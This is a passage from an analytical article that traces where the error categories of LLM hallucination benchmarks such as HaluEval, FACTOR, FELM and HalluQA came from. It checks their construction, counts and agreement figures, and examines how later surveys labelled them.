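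Six of the ten patterns thus belong to a family that goes back to Maynez and colleagues, whom both Das and colleagues and Cao and colleagues cite. The four for question answering come instead from the 79 failures that Zheng and colleagues sorted. Even someone who had relied on the survey would have met much of the older vocabulary there, because Ji and colleagues kept the reviewed papers' original terms in their section on summarization.

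### From a pattern to a yes-or-no question

Li and colleagues built the 30,000 items for the three tasks automatically. The prompts for question answering use a running example about a road in Kentucky, which makes the steps easy to follow:

1. They drew 10,000 questions at random from HotpotQA, each with a right answer and a passage of relevant knowledge. In the running example, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60.
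2. They gave ChatGPT the question, the passage and the right answer, and told it to write a false answer by one of the four patterns. Each pattern came with demonstrations. For factualness, the demonstration was "U.S. Highway 70". The false answer could be only about five words longer than the right one, presumably so that its length would not give it away.
3. They did this in two ways. In one, ChatGPT received the whole instruction at once. In the other, it received the instruction in parts over a conversation and had to master each part before going on. This gave two false candidates for each question.
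4. They had ChatGPT choose between the candidates. The demonstrations for this step pair a right answer with a wrong one, Highway 60 with Highway 70, and tell ChatGPT to pick the right one. In actual use both candidates were false, so ChatGPT would pick whichever looked more like the truth.
5. They tested models by showing them a question with either its right answer or its false one. The model had to reply "Yes" if the answer contained a hallucination and "No" if it did not.

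The patterns are used in the second step and again in the fifth, because the test prompt describes all four and gives examples of each. Scoring does not use them, so a model that answers "Yes" to the Highway 70 example is correct whether or not it could identify the kind of error.

ChatGPT's accuracy in this test was 62.59% for question answering, 72.40% for dialogue and 58.53% for summaries. Guessing would score about 50%, so the result for summaries is poor. Li and colleagues left the passage out of the question-answering test, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge. When they supplied facts from Wikipedia, accuracy rose to 76.83%.

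### The 5,000 human-annotated responses

The rest of HaluEval consists of real ChatGPT responses to general requests and does not use the ten patterns. Li and colleagues began with 52,000 requests from the training data of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. They had ChatGPT answer each request three times and kept the 5,000 requests whose answers differed most, because earlier research had found that a model's answers tend to differ when it is making things up.

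Three people then read each response, answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it contained a hallucination, and marked any hallucinated passages. A majority vote settled disagreements. The annotators were told to look for content that was unverifiable, non-factual or irrelevant. When a user asked for the oldest photo of a cat, ChatGPT described a daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon" from 1840, which Li and colleagues count as unverifiable. Their example of a non-factual error is a list of American historical dates in which ChatGPT put the signing of the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776, although it took place mainly on 2 August.

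The annotators did not record which of the three aspects applied, so the 977 out of 5,000 responses that contained a hallucination cannot be divided into unverifiable, non-factual and irrelevant ones. This rate of 19.5% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT hallucinated in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues had selected requests that were likely to produce hallucinations.

For the same reason, the reported kappa of 0.811 measures only whether annotators agreed on "Yes" or "No", not whether they could tell the three aspects apart. It is high partly because Li and colleagues chose the thirty applicants who agreed best with the researchers on a trial set. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, had annotators choose among the paper's categories and reported a kappa of 0.809.

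The kappa is also puzzling because Li and colleagues reported the same value in the preprint, where they counted 616 hallucinated responses instead of 977. If the additional 361 came from new judgements, the kappa would probably have changed at least in the third decimal place. They may have carried the old figure over.

With the preprint's lower count of 616 hallucinated responses, a program that always answered "No" would be right 87.7% of the time on this part of the benchmark. That is slightly better than the best of the four models that Li and colleagues tested then, which scored 87.60%. ChatGPT scored 86.22%.

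### How many items follow each pattern

Li and colleagues published the number of items for each pattern and the number that ChatGPT failed to classify correctly. The table below compares these counts with the distribution of errors in the three source studies. For dialogue, the shares cover only the three categories that HaluEval kept.

| Pattern | Share of errors in the source study | Items in HaluEval | ChatGPT's failures | Failures as a share of items |
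|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 20% | 2,280 | 1,559 | 68% |
| Factualness | 39% | 1,378 | 245 | 18% |
| Specificity | 18% | 5,102 | 278 | 5% |
| Inference | 23% | 1,240 | 1,027 | 83% |
| Extrinsic-soft | 63% | 8,330 | 465 | 6% |
| Extrinsic-hard | 32% | 1,196 | 344 | 29% |
| Extrinsic-grouped | 5% | 474 | 82 | 17% |
| Factual | 48% | 2,614 | 3,106 | 119% |
| Non-factual | 46% | 3,562 | 705 | 20% |
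| Intrinsic | 6% | 3,824 | 57 | 1% |

HaluEval's mix of errors differs greatly from the mix that models produce on their own. Specificity errors were the rarest type in Zheng and colleagues' study but account for half of HaluEval's question-answering items. Intrinsic errors made up 6% of the hallucinations that Cao and colleagues found but are the largest group among HaluEval's summaries. In dialogue, 8,330 of the 10,000 items replace one name with another plausible one, so a dialogue score on HaluEval mostly measures how well a model spots that kind of swap.

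The counts suggest that ChatGPT picked some patterns more often than others, although it was supposed to pick at random. The filtering step would favour extrinsic-soft, because Spielberg is a more believable director than Joe Biden, but filtering alone can't explain its 83% share. If ChatGPT had picked each of the three dialogue patterns equally often, and independently for the two candidates, at least one candidate would have been extrinsic-soft in 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, of cases. Even a filter that chose extrinsic-soft whenever it was available could not have exceeded that. To reach 83%, ChatGPT must have picked extrinsic-soft at least 59% of the time. The same calculation for specificity gives a maximum of 44%, but the actual share was 51%.

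All this assumes that the counts are correct, and it is unclear how Li and colleagues obtained them. Their prompt has ChatGPT return only the false answer, without naming the pattern it used. The released data files don't record the pattern either. Each question-answering item has four fields, for the knowledge, the question, the right answer and the hallucinated answer, and the dialogue and summarization files are structured similarly. Nobody can therefore recount the items or calculate a new model's score by pattern. EvalScope, a tool that runs HaluEval on current models, treats the benchmark as 30,000 yes-or-no items and divides them only by task.

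### Problems in the analysis by pattern

The table lists 3,106 ChatGPT failures among the 2,614 items in the factual summarization pattern, which is impossible. The total for summarization looks plausible, since the failures in the table add up to 3,868 and an accuracy of 58.53% on 10,000 items means about 4,147 mistakes. The error therefore seems to lie in how Li and colleagues assigned items to patterns, either when counting failures or when counting all items.

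It is also uncertain which question-answering pattern comes first, because Li and colleagues number the patterns in their counts instead of naming them. The table above follows the preprint's analysis, which lists comprehension first. The prompt, however, lists factualness first and comprehension second. If the counts follow the prompt's order, the figures for these two patterns should be swapped, and the pattern that ChatGPT failed on 1,559 times was factualness.

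These problems matter because Li and colleagues drew a conclusion from the counts. In the conference version, they observe that over half of ChatGPT's failures in each task come from that task's first pattern. They describe these patterns as hallucinations that are factually correct but conflict with the context, and infer that models either lack the knowledge to identify such cases or fail to connect it. In the preprint, they had used "factually correct" only for summaries.

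The description fits summaries, where failures outnumber items, but not the other two tasks. In the dialogue prompt, the example for the first pattern is the false claim that Steven Spielberg directed *The Dark Knight*. The first example in the question-answering prompt, Highway 70, is also false.

For dialogue, the share of failures in the first pattern, extrinsic-soft, is also misleading. This pattern accounts for 52% of the failures but 83% of the items, and ChatGPT failed on it less often per item than on either of the other patterns. Das and colleagues found the reverse when they trained detectors on each category separately. Extrinsic-soft was the hardest for their detectors, with an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 75%, against 87% for extrinsic-hard and 91% for extrinsic-grouped. ChatGPT may simply differ from the small detectors of the time, but it would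 be strange for a model to detect the Spielberg error more readily than the Joe Biden one. Mistaken pattern labels seem at least as likely an explanation.

HaluEval therefore offers little reliable evidence about which kinds of hallucination are hard for models to recognize. The overall accuracy figures are unaffected because they do not depend on the patterns.

### FACTOR: the same kind of borrowing

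Two months after HaluEval, *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduced FACTOR, another benchmark that took its categories from a study of a single task. FACTOR tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true sentence than to false variations of it. Each item has the opening of a text and four possible next sentences, the original and three false variations. The model passes if it gives the original the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word).

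To vary the false sentences, Muhlgay and colleagues state that they "adopt the error typology introduced in FRANK", a 2021 study by Pagnoni and colleagues of factual errors in machine-written summaries. They use five of its error types. Their example is a text about an official named Donne, whose original next sentence is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985":

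- Entity error: he became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands instead.
- Predicate error: he declined the position of Chief Justice.
- Circumstance error: the year is 1987.
- Coreference error: "his" and "he" become "her" and "she".
- Link error: he became Chief Justice before completing his term.

Like HaluEval, FACTOR turned categories for describing summarizers' mistakes into instructions for making mistakes. Muhlgay and colleagues explain that an error in FRANK is an inconsistency between a summary and its source document. FACTOR has no summaries, so they define an error as an inconsistency with the original sentence or with the text before it.

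Muhlgay and colleagues kept better track of the categories than Li and colleagues did. They wrote a separate prompt for each error type and had a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT write out its planned edit before each false sentence. Other models then removed candidates that did not contradict the original or did not read fluently. Muhlgay and colleagues picked sentences of different types from the remaining candidates where they could.

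Finally, FACTOR's designers checked a sample by hand. In the Wikipedia version, 97.6% of the sampled sentences were false. By type, 43% were entity errors, 25% predicate errors and 24% circumstance errors. Coreference and link errors together made up under 8%, because fewer sentences allow them. FACTOR's error types are therefore also unevenly distributed, though its designers established this by reading the sentences.

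## FELM and HalluQA: categories from observed failures and from TruthfulQA

FELM names no paper as the source of its categories, whereas HaluEval and FACTOR do. HalluQA credits TruthfulQA with its standard for judging answers and with inspiring many of its misleading questions. To work out where FELM and HalluQA got their categories, we have to look at the questions collected for them, the models tested beforehand and the dates of the work.

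### What FELM tests

Chen and colleagues built FELM to test factuality evaluators, which are programs that check whether another model's text is true. On the project page, they call it a "meta benchmark". An evaluator receives a question and the numbered segments of ChatGPT's answer, and has to list the segments that contain errors. A model with a high FELM score is therefore good at finding errors, but it may still make many of its own.

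The benchmark has 847 responses and 4,427 segments, of which 785 are wrong. (The paper gives 4,425 segments, but the counts by domain on the project page add up to 4,427.) The responses come from five domains:

| Domain | Main source of the questions | Responses | Faulty segments | GPT-4's best F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | TruthfulQA | 184 | 147 | 53.6% |
| Science and technology | Quora and exam questions | 125 | 101 | 34.7% |
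| Writing and recommendation | ChatGPT, imitating the designers' examples | 136 | 267 | 52.2% |
| Mathematics | MATH, a set of competition problems | 194 | 122 | 38.4% |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 208 | 148 | 63.8% |
| All | | 847 | 785 | 48.3% |

For mathematics and reasoning, the designers mostly picked questions that text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. The F1 score for each domain is the best GPT-4 reached with any method. The last row gives its score with the best single method, which supplied GPT-4 with text from the web pages the annotators had consulted.

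The other two models did much worse. Their best overall F1 scores were 32.5% for Vicuna-33B, an open model, and 25.5% for ChatGPT. A program that flagged every segment as wrong would score about 30%, because it would catch all the errors and about 18% of its flags would be right. ChatGPT, by contrast, found 2.9% of the faulty segments when Chen and colleagues simply asked it for them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did badly because it made all the errors in FELM, and models have more trouble spotting their own mistakes. This may be part of the reason, but ChatGPT was hardly worse than Vicuna in balanced accuracy, which gives correct and incorrect segments equal weight. The project page lists 55.9% for ChatGPT and 56.5% for Vicuna, where guessing would give 50%.

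### FELM's four error types

The annotators chose from these types:

- Knowledge error: the model gets a fact wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge. ChatGPT named Barbara Liskov as the first woman to receive a doctorate in computer science. The annotator's correction was Mary Kenneth Keller, who received hers in 1965.
- Reasoning error: the model uses faulty logic. Asked which of inch, kilogram, centimeter and yard doesn't belong with the others, ChatGPT picked yard.
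- Irrelevant error: the content has nothing to do with the request. Asked for online courses on the programming language Python, ChatGPT included a book.
- Fooled error: the model misses a falsehood or a joke in the prompt. A user asked whether to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on Friday the 13th. ChatGPT answered that there was no reason to worry about this, although New Year's Day is always 1 January.

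These types mostly describe how the model went wrong, whereas the surveys' categories describe what the output conflicts with. The answer about New Year's Day agrees with what the user wrote but conflicts with the calendar, so under Zhang and colleagues' scheme it would be a fact-conflicting hallucination, like the answer about Liskov. FELM separates the two, which seems useful because ChatGPT could presumably give the date of New Year's Day but failed to apply it.

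The boundaries between the types are not very firm. The Python book is not an online course, so the irrelevant error could also be a knowledge error. ChatGPT justified its choice of yard by claiming that a yard measures distance, "which is not the same as length". An annotator could reasonably call that a knowledge error too.

For mathematics and reasoning, Chen and colleagues fixed the error type by rule, so annotators did not have to choose it. The rule covers 270 of the 785 faulty segments, so for about a third of the errors the type gives no information beyond the domain. Annotators chose the types of the other 515.

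We don't know how reliably the annotators assigned the types, because Chen and colleagues give no separate figure for agreement on them. The two annotators of each response agreed on whether a segment was wrong for 90.7% of segments. Because most segments are correct, chance alone would produce about 71% agreement, so the corresponding kappa is roughly 0.68.

FELM also reports no detection scores by error type. Because the released data include the type of each faulty segment, other researchers could still calculate, for example, the share of fooled errors that an evaluator catches. They could not calculate an F1 score for each type in the same way, because F1 also depends on false alarms, which are correct segments flagged as faulty and so have no error type.

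### Where FELM's types came from

FELM cites no survey of hallucination, although the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues had been public for well over a year. It does cite Maynez and colleagues, HaluEval, and FRANK, the study of summarization errors that supplied FACTOR's categories, so Chen and colleagues knew of several existing sets of categories. None of them looks much like FELM's four types, apart from the word "irrelevant" in HaluEval's instructions to annotators.

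The survey by Zhang and colleagues almost certainly came too late to influence FELM's four types. NeurIPS 2023, which accepted FELM, required full papers by 7 June 2023, the same day FELM's code repository was created. A complete draft must therefore have existed almost three months before the survey appeared. That draft may not have contained all four types, but the annotators needed a list of types to work from, and a benchmark paper would have had little to report without their labels.

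FELM's error categories more likely came from the mistakes themselves. Some of its questions come from public collections of chatbot failures. Borji (2023), in *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, sorted such failures into eleven categories, including reasoning, factual errors, mathematics, coding, and wit and humor, and acknowledges that the choice of categories was arbitrary. Borji's first two categories, reasoning and factual errors, correspond to FELM's reasoning and knowledge errors, and the humor category might explain why FELM's definition of a fooled error mentions jokes. But neither "fooled" nor "irrelevant" is among Borji's categories, and anyone who read a few dozen bad answers would probably come up with "reasoning" and "factual errors" independently.

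Another of these collections had no fixed set of error categories to borrow. In *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, Marcus invited the public to submit errors to a shared database. Contributors had to name the model and briefly describe the error but could leave out its type.

TruthfulQA may have suggested FELM's "fooled error" type, but this is a guess, since Chen and colleagues don't discuss how they arrived at it. Many of FELM's world-knowledge questions come from TruthfulQA, including some from its politics category. That category includes the question "Why is Northern Ireland part of England?" A model that explains why, instead of pointing out that Northern Ireland isn't part of England, has made what FELM calls a fooled error.

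On this evidence, the verdict for FELM is "devised independently". The submission deadline makes this verdict much stronger than it would be from the missing citations alone.

### How OpenFactCheck reused FELM's types

FELM's types had at least one later user. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFactCheck*, combined seven existing sets of questions into a collection of 6,480 for testing whether models answer truthfully. FELM's 184 world-knowledge questions are among them. They also listed the types of error that each set was likely to draw out:

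- Knowledge error: the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has learned something false.
- Over-commitment error: the model fails to recognize falsehoods or jokes in the prompt or in its own earlier text.
- Disability error: the model cannot look up current information, such as today's price of gas in New York.

The first two types are FELM's knowledge errors and fooled errors, with the latter renamed over-commitment. The mention of jokes shows the borrowing, because over-commitment could easily be defined without it. Wang and colleagues left out FELM's other two types, reasoning errors and irrelevance. They argue that reasoning errors mainly appear in tests of mathematics and reasoning, and that irrelevance has more to do with how helpful a response is.

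The definitions show that the two types Wang and colleagues kept came from FELM, but the citations beside those types are to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. One is for ways to reduce knowledge errors, and the other is for the tendency of models to over-commit to a false premise. Wang and colleagues cite FELM where they explain which types they left out. The survey may well have supplied the new name and the idea of including the model's own earlier text.

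There is some reason to separate knowledge errors from over-commitment errors. One of the seven sets, Snowball, has 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. GPT-4 got 65.5% of them wrong, but Wang and colleagues note that it could identify 87% of its own mistakes when it had to justify them. Many of these mistakes therefore seem to come from committing to an answer too early rather than from missing knowledge.

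The labels are rather coarse, though, because *OpenFactCheck* assigns them to whole sets of questions. FreshQA, another of the seven, gets only the label for disability errors, although one of its four groups consists of questions with false premises. FELM's world-knowledge questions get only the label for knowledge errors, so the benchmark that contributed the fooled error category has no questions with that label.

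### TruthfulQA's two causes of false answers

HalluQA draws more on TruthfulQA than FELM does. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguished two reasons a language model might give a false answer. One is that the model has not learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, but the correct product is 152,643.

The other is that training encourages the false answer. A language model learns to continue text as people would, and people often repeat misconceptions. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods, which they defined as false answers with a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. For example, when they asked the largest GPT-3 model what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

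Because a larger model fits its training text better, it should make fewer mistakes of the first kind and more imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions to draw out imitative falsehoods, and larger models did tend to be less truthful on them. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

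TruthfulQA tested many questions on GPT-3 and dropped those that it consistently answered correctly, so some of the remaining questions might have been hard only because of unusual phrasing. To check this, the paper also tested models on questions with the same syntax that did not touch on misconceptions. Larger models did better on these, which suggests that the phrasing did not cause the difficulty.

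### What alignment and scale fixed in Llama 2

By 2023, Cheng and colleagues suspected that TruthfulQA was out of date. Its designers had written it to draw false answers from models trained only to continue text, but most people now used chat models, which get further training, called alignment, to follow instructions and respond as people prefer.

To see what had changed, they tested versions of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Alignment raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 29% to 67% for the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters. Using the 70-billion-parameter model without alignment raised it only to 37%. (This increase does not refute the prediction about size, because Lin and colleagues had also found that larger models were more informative.)

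They then took the three TruthfulQA categories that had improved most after alignment, and the three that had improved most with size, and read the questions that the models now answered correctly. Alignment had mainly fixed questions like these:

- What will the price of bitcoin do over the next twenty years, given that it rose over the last twenty? The unaligned model predicted a rise, and the aligned one said that it was hard to predict.
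- What do you disagree with your friends about? The aligned model pointed out that it was an AI and had no friends.
- What happens if a girl kisses a frog? The aligned model treated the prince as part of a fairy tale.

Larger models had correctly answered questions that smaller ones got wrong, such as why Northern Ireland is part of England and whether Mother Teresa was alive when she became a saint. Cheng and colleagues noticed that many of these questions require background knowledge. They concluded that alignment can reduce imitative falsehoods but does little for what they called factual errors, so a benchmark should test for both. They cited the study by Zheng and colleagues, which had supplied HaluEval's patterns for question answering, as evidence that chat models still struggle with knowledge.

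The Llama 2 results divide less neatly. One of the three categories that improved most with model size contains questions such as "Are all dogs dogs?", which requires no background knowledge but which the smaller model answered with "No". Cheng and colleagues describe these questions as tests of basic reasoning. HalluQA has no part for reasoning errors, so its second category covers only some of what improved with model size.

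### HalluQA's 450 questions

HalluQA has three parts. The first two aim at imitative falsehoods and the third at factual errors. To enter the benchmark, a question had to defeat particular models:

| Part | Questions | Who wrote them | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 175 | The designers, from 20 question patterns | GLM-130B, a pre-trained model, gave an imitative falsehood in three of five tries |
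| Misleading-hard | 69 | The designers, from trick questions popular on the Chinese internet | ChatGPT served as the target |
| Knowledge | 206 | Ten graduate interns | ChatGPT and Puyu, another chat model, each failed at least three times in five |

Cheng and colleagues based the patterns for the first part on TruthfulQA questions that models answered correctly after alignment, and filled them with Chinese customs and legends. One question is what kind of tree grows on the moon, and the tempting wrong answer is osmanthus, which comes from a legend. The knowledge questions are more like exam questions, such as what set off the Battle of Yiling. The interns first collected about 1,000 questions, and an expert selected the final 206.

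The misleading-hard part fits the category of imitative falsehoods less well. One question asks whether SF Express or Dongfeng Express is faster. SF Express is a well-known courier, but there is no courier called Dongfeng Express. A model that names SF Express has treated a joke as a serious question, which FELM would classify as a fooled error. It hasn't repeated a common misconception, which the definition of an imitative falsehood seems to require. FELM appeared four days before HalluQA, which doesn't cite it, so the two teams probably identified this weakness independently.

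GPT-4 scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers. It did this five times per answer, and the majority judgment became the score. On 600 sampled answers from six models, GPT-4's judgments matched the researchers' 93.5% of the time, and the lowest rate for any one model's answers was 86%. Some disagreements arose because GPT-4 itself hallucinated.

HalluQA's final score is the share of answers without a hallucination, but it counts more kinds of answers as hallucinations than TruthfulQA does. TruthfulQA treats "I don't know" as truthful, while HalluQA treats it as a hallucination unless the reference answers include a statement that the question has no answer. HalluQA also counts gibberish and correct information that doesn't address the question as hallucinations. On the knowledge part, the score is therefore closer to ordinary accuracy than to a measure of how often a model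 makes things up.

### Do the two kinds need different remedies?

Cheng and colleagues tested 24 models and argued that the two kinds of hallucination need different remedies. Alignment should deal with misleading questions, while more knowledge or retrieval (looking up outside sources) should deal with factual errors. The averages below are of their scores for each model:

| Type of model | Misleading | Misleading-hard | Knowledge |
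|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained (8 models) | 22.8% | 20.3% | 33.6% |
| Chat (12 models) | 61.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Chat with retrieval (4 models) | 63.4% | 38.0% | 74.8% |

The results seem to support the argument. Chat models did far better than pre-trained models on misleading questions and slightly worse on knowledge questions, and retrieval helped mainly with knowledge questions. Because the groups contain different models, a fairer test of alignment is to compare the seven models that appear both with and without it. Alignment raised their average on misleading questions from 25% to 61%, and every model improved.

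On the misleading-hard part, alignment made no real difference, as the same seven models went from 21% to 19%. Yet Cheng and colleagues introduced the whole misleading half of HalluQA as something that alignment could mainly fix. They did recognize that these questions remained a stubborn problem, and recommended that developers of retrieval models focus on them. Retrieval doesn't seem to solve the problem either, since GPT-4 scored 58% without it and the best retrieval model scored 46%. The two misleading parts therefore behave like separate categories.

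On knowledge questions, the average score of the seven models fell from 33% to 26% after alignment, with declines in five of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models lose some knowledge during alignment. Their method could also explain the drop. They kept only knowledge questions that two chat models had failed, which may make the questions harder for chat models in general. Chat models may also admit ignorance more often, which HalluQA counts as hallucination.

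The filter could exaggerate the benefit of alignment for misleading questions too, because those questions were kept only if a pre-trained model failed them. But it probably doesn't explain all of such a large increase, especially since alignment also had a large effect on TruthfulQA.

The evidence on size is the weakest, because the models compared differ little in size and the larger ones may also have had better training data. Four families include both a smaller pre-trained model, with about 7 billion parameters, and a larger one, with 13 or 14 billion. The larger models scored about 5 points higher on knowledge questions but about 8 points higher on misleading ones. These results don't suggest that size helps with factual errors in particular.

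The case for retrieval is better. Retrieval raised knowledge scores by almost 48 points on average and hardly changed scores on misleading questions. The comparison is imperfect because the four retrieval models are different products from the chat models, and Cheng and colleagues inferred from one model's answers about recent sports results that it used retrieval. One chat model, abab5.5-chat, also reached 58% on knowledge without any known retrieval. Still, the gap is large, and looking things up should help more with obscure facts than with trick questions.

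HalluQA's results are fairly good evidence for distinguishing common misconceptions, which alignment reduces, from missing facts, which retrieval supplies. They don't support treating jokes and trick questions as imitative falsehoods. The results come from 2023 models, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Where HalluQA's categories came from

Cheng and colleagues cite two surveys, one on pre-trained models and one on alignment, but none on hallucination. In their review of related work, they cite Maynez and colleagues and a translation study for the older meaning of "hallucination", which is output inconsistent with its input. They say that for chatbots the term mainly means plausible content that is inconsistent with reality.

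HalluQA's designers probably had their two categories before they could have read the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so a division that grew out of testing it cannot be older than that. The survey appeared in early September and HalluQA in early October. If the categories had come from the survey, the designers would have had about a month to write and filter their own questions, supervise the interns who collected about 1,000 more, and test 24 models.

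Cheng and colleagues' account of the Llama 2 tests leaves out a likely influence: TruthfulQA's introduction had already distinguished imitative falsehoods from other errors and predicted that larger models would make fewer of the other errors. Cheng and colleagues kept the name of the first kind and narrowed the second from anything the model had failed to learn, such as multiplication, to missing factual knowledge. They added the role of alignment, which Lin and colleagues could not have studied in the same way in 2021, before chat models were common.

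HalluQA's categories therefore also count as "devised independently" of the surveys, but they clearly draw on TruthfulQA, an earlier benchmark. "Imitative falsehoods" comes directly from TruthfulQA, and "factual errors" is probably a narrower version of the other half of TruthfulQA's distinction.

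## How surveys classified benchmarks that already existed

HaluEval, FELM and HalluQA took little or nothing from the surveys of hallucination. But many readers first learn of these benchmarks from a survey that sorts them into its own categories. Some of those labels are wrong, and at least one later paper has repeated the errors.

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the fourth benchmark in this comparison, HaluEval 2.0, a successor to HaluEval with the same first author, Junyi Li. It has 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. The tested model answers each question, and GPT-4 then checks the answer for false statements.

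### Five benchmarks and four sets of labels

The table shows how four papers classify these benchmarks and TruthfulQA. The test format comes second where a paper also classifies it.

| Benchmark | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Fact-conflicting; generation and discrimination | Factuality; written answers and multiple choice | Imitative falsehoods only | Factuality, not hallucination |
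| HaluEval | Fact-conflicting; discrimination | Faithfulness; detection | Factual errors only | No label |
| FELM | Fact-conflicting; discrimination | Factuality and faithfulness; detection | No label | No label |
| HalluQA | Fact-conflicting; discrimination | Factuality; written answers | Both kinds (their own benchmark) | Hallucination, in a passing mention |
| HaluEval 2.0 | Fact-conflicting; discrimination | Factuality; written answers | Published later | Factuality, not hallucination |

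All of these labels came after the benchmarks, except the one Cheng and colleagues gave HalluQA. Zhang and colleagues' labels come from their 2025 journal version. They must have added the last three rows after September 2023, because none of those benchmarks was public when they posted their first two versions. Huang and colleagues had already labelled the first four benchmarks in November 2023, about five weeks after FELM and HalluQA appeared.

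### Is HaluEval about facts or faithfulness?

The two surveys give HaluEval opposite labels. Zhang and colleagues list it among benchmarks for fact-conflicting hallucination and add that all the benchmarks in their table focus on factuality. Huang and colleagues mark it as evaluating faithfulness but not factuality.

The label "fact-conflicting" does not fit HaluEval's 10,000 summarization items very well. Some of the hallucinated summaries only add a true detail that is missing from the source document. One, for example, adds that the park in a story about a chameleon is in Cardiff. Such details agree with verifiable world knowledge, so they are not fact-conflicting by Zhang and colleagues' definition. HaluEval still counts these summaries as hallucinated, so a model that checked them only against world knowledge would answer "No" and be marked wrong. HaluEval's designers put about a quarter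 of the hallucinated summaries in this group, though their count is not very reliable.

Summaries that contradict their article are harder to classify. The articles are news reports, so most of these summaries are presumably false too. But many of the events are too minor for any reference work to record, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the article. A summary can also contradict its article and still be true if the article is wrong or out of date.

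Zhang and colleagues may not have had HaluEval's summaries in mind. They give the benchmark's size as 35,000, which counts every item, but they list its task formats as question answering and task instructions. This list omits dialogue and summarization, which account for 20,000 of the items.

The faithfulness label fits the way the false answers were written. ChatGPT was given a passage, a set of facts or a document, and was mostly supposed to contradict it. In this sense, all 30,000 automatically built items contain unfaithful text. But the question-answering test leaves out the passage, so it tests models on facts.

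The faithfulness label fits the remaining 5,000 items, which are real ChatGPT responses, even less well. Huang and colleagues listed these in a separate row of the table and marked them for faithfulness too. HaluEval's annotators had looked for unverifiable, non-factual and irrelevant content. Irrelevant content could count as instruction inconsistency, a kind of faithfulness hallucination, but the other two are what Huang and colleagues call factuality hallucination.

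Labeling the parts separately would be more accurate. The summaries test faithfulness, the questions test factuality, and the 5,000 general responses test some of each. The dialogue items mostly contain false claims about people, films and places, so they seem closer to factuality.

### Labels that follow the format of the test

HaluEval's label fits a pattern in Huang and colleagues' November 2023 table of 16 benchmarks. The nine benchmarks that test whether a system can detect hallucinations in existing text all have the faithfulness label, and none of the other seven does. In the caption, they explain that the two columns show whether a benchmark is used "to evaluate LLM's factuality or to detect faithfulness hallucination". This wording ties each kind of hallucination to a kind of test, but their definitions do not.

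For some of the nine, the label is right anyway. LSum and ScreenEval, for example, contain summaries of documents or television scripts, so there is a source to be faithful to. But two others have no such source:

- SelfCheckGPT-Wikibio consists of articles that GPT-3 wrote about given subjects. By Huang and colleagues' own description, annotators judged the factuality of each sentence.
- PHD consists of passages that ChatGPT wrote about entities from Wikipedia. Annotators sorted them into factual, non-factual and unverifiable.

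Both should have the factuality label under the survey's own definitions, and neither does.

FELM is the only one of the nine benchmarks labeled as testing both factuality and faithfulness. Huang and colleagues describe it only as a test of factuality and do not explain the faithfulness label. The label is defensible because FELM's reasoning errors resemble their category of logical inconsistency, and its "irrelevant" errors resemble instruction inconsistency. HaluEval's 5,000 general responses would get both labels by the same argument.

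### Generation or discrimination?

Mistakes about format may be less common, since a reader can check the format by looking at what the tested model has to do. Zhang and colleagues separate generation benchmarks from discrimination benchmarks, and count TruthfulQA as both because it also has a multiple-choice version. HaluEval and FELM clearly test discrimination.

In the original version of HalluQA, Cheng and colleagues scored written answers, so Huang and colleagues list the benchmark as generative question answering.

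Zhang and colleagues may have applied the discrimination label because they had a multiple-choice version of HalluQA in mind. Such a version would be easy to make, since each misleading question comes with four correct and four incorrect answers, and each knowledge question with at least one of each. But they cite the original paper, so the label is at best incomplete.

Their entry for HaluEval 2.0 is harder to explain, because they mark it as discriminative but list two metrics that apply only to written answers. Li and colleagues define the micro hallucination rate as the share of false statements in each response, averaged over all responses. The macro rate is the share of responses with at least one false statement. If a model writes one answer with one false statement out of four and another with two true statements, the micro rate is the average of 25% and 0%, or 12.5%, and the macro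 rate is 50%. The mix-up may have arisen because Li and colleagues also reported how well models recognized hallucinations in the original HaluEval.

The entry also lists 11,770 questions for HaluEval 2.0 instead of 8,770. The difference of 3,000 equals the number of general-knowledge questions in the benchmark, so somebody may have counted those twice.

These mistakes matter to anyone who uses the table to choose a test. HaluEval measures whether a model can spot false text, while HalluQA measures whether it avoids writing false text. The table lists "discrimination", "question answering" and "accuracy" for both, so they look interchangeable apart from their size.

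### HalluQA's own table of other benchmarks

Surveys are not the only papers that classify finished benchmarks. Designers of new benchmarks often include a table that compares their work with earlier datasets. Cheng and colleagues compared HalluQA with TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ChineseFactEval, a set of 125 Chinese questions, by asking whether each dataset:

- tests imitative falsehoods
- tests factual errors
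- is adversarial, meaning that its designers selected questions that particular models had failed
- is specific to Chinese
- was written by people

HalluQA is the only dataset with all five properties, which is expected because its designers chose the properties. ChineseFactEval comes closest, lacking only adversarial selection.

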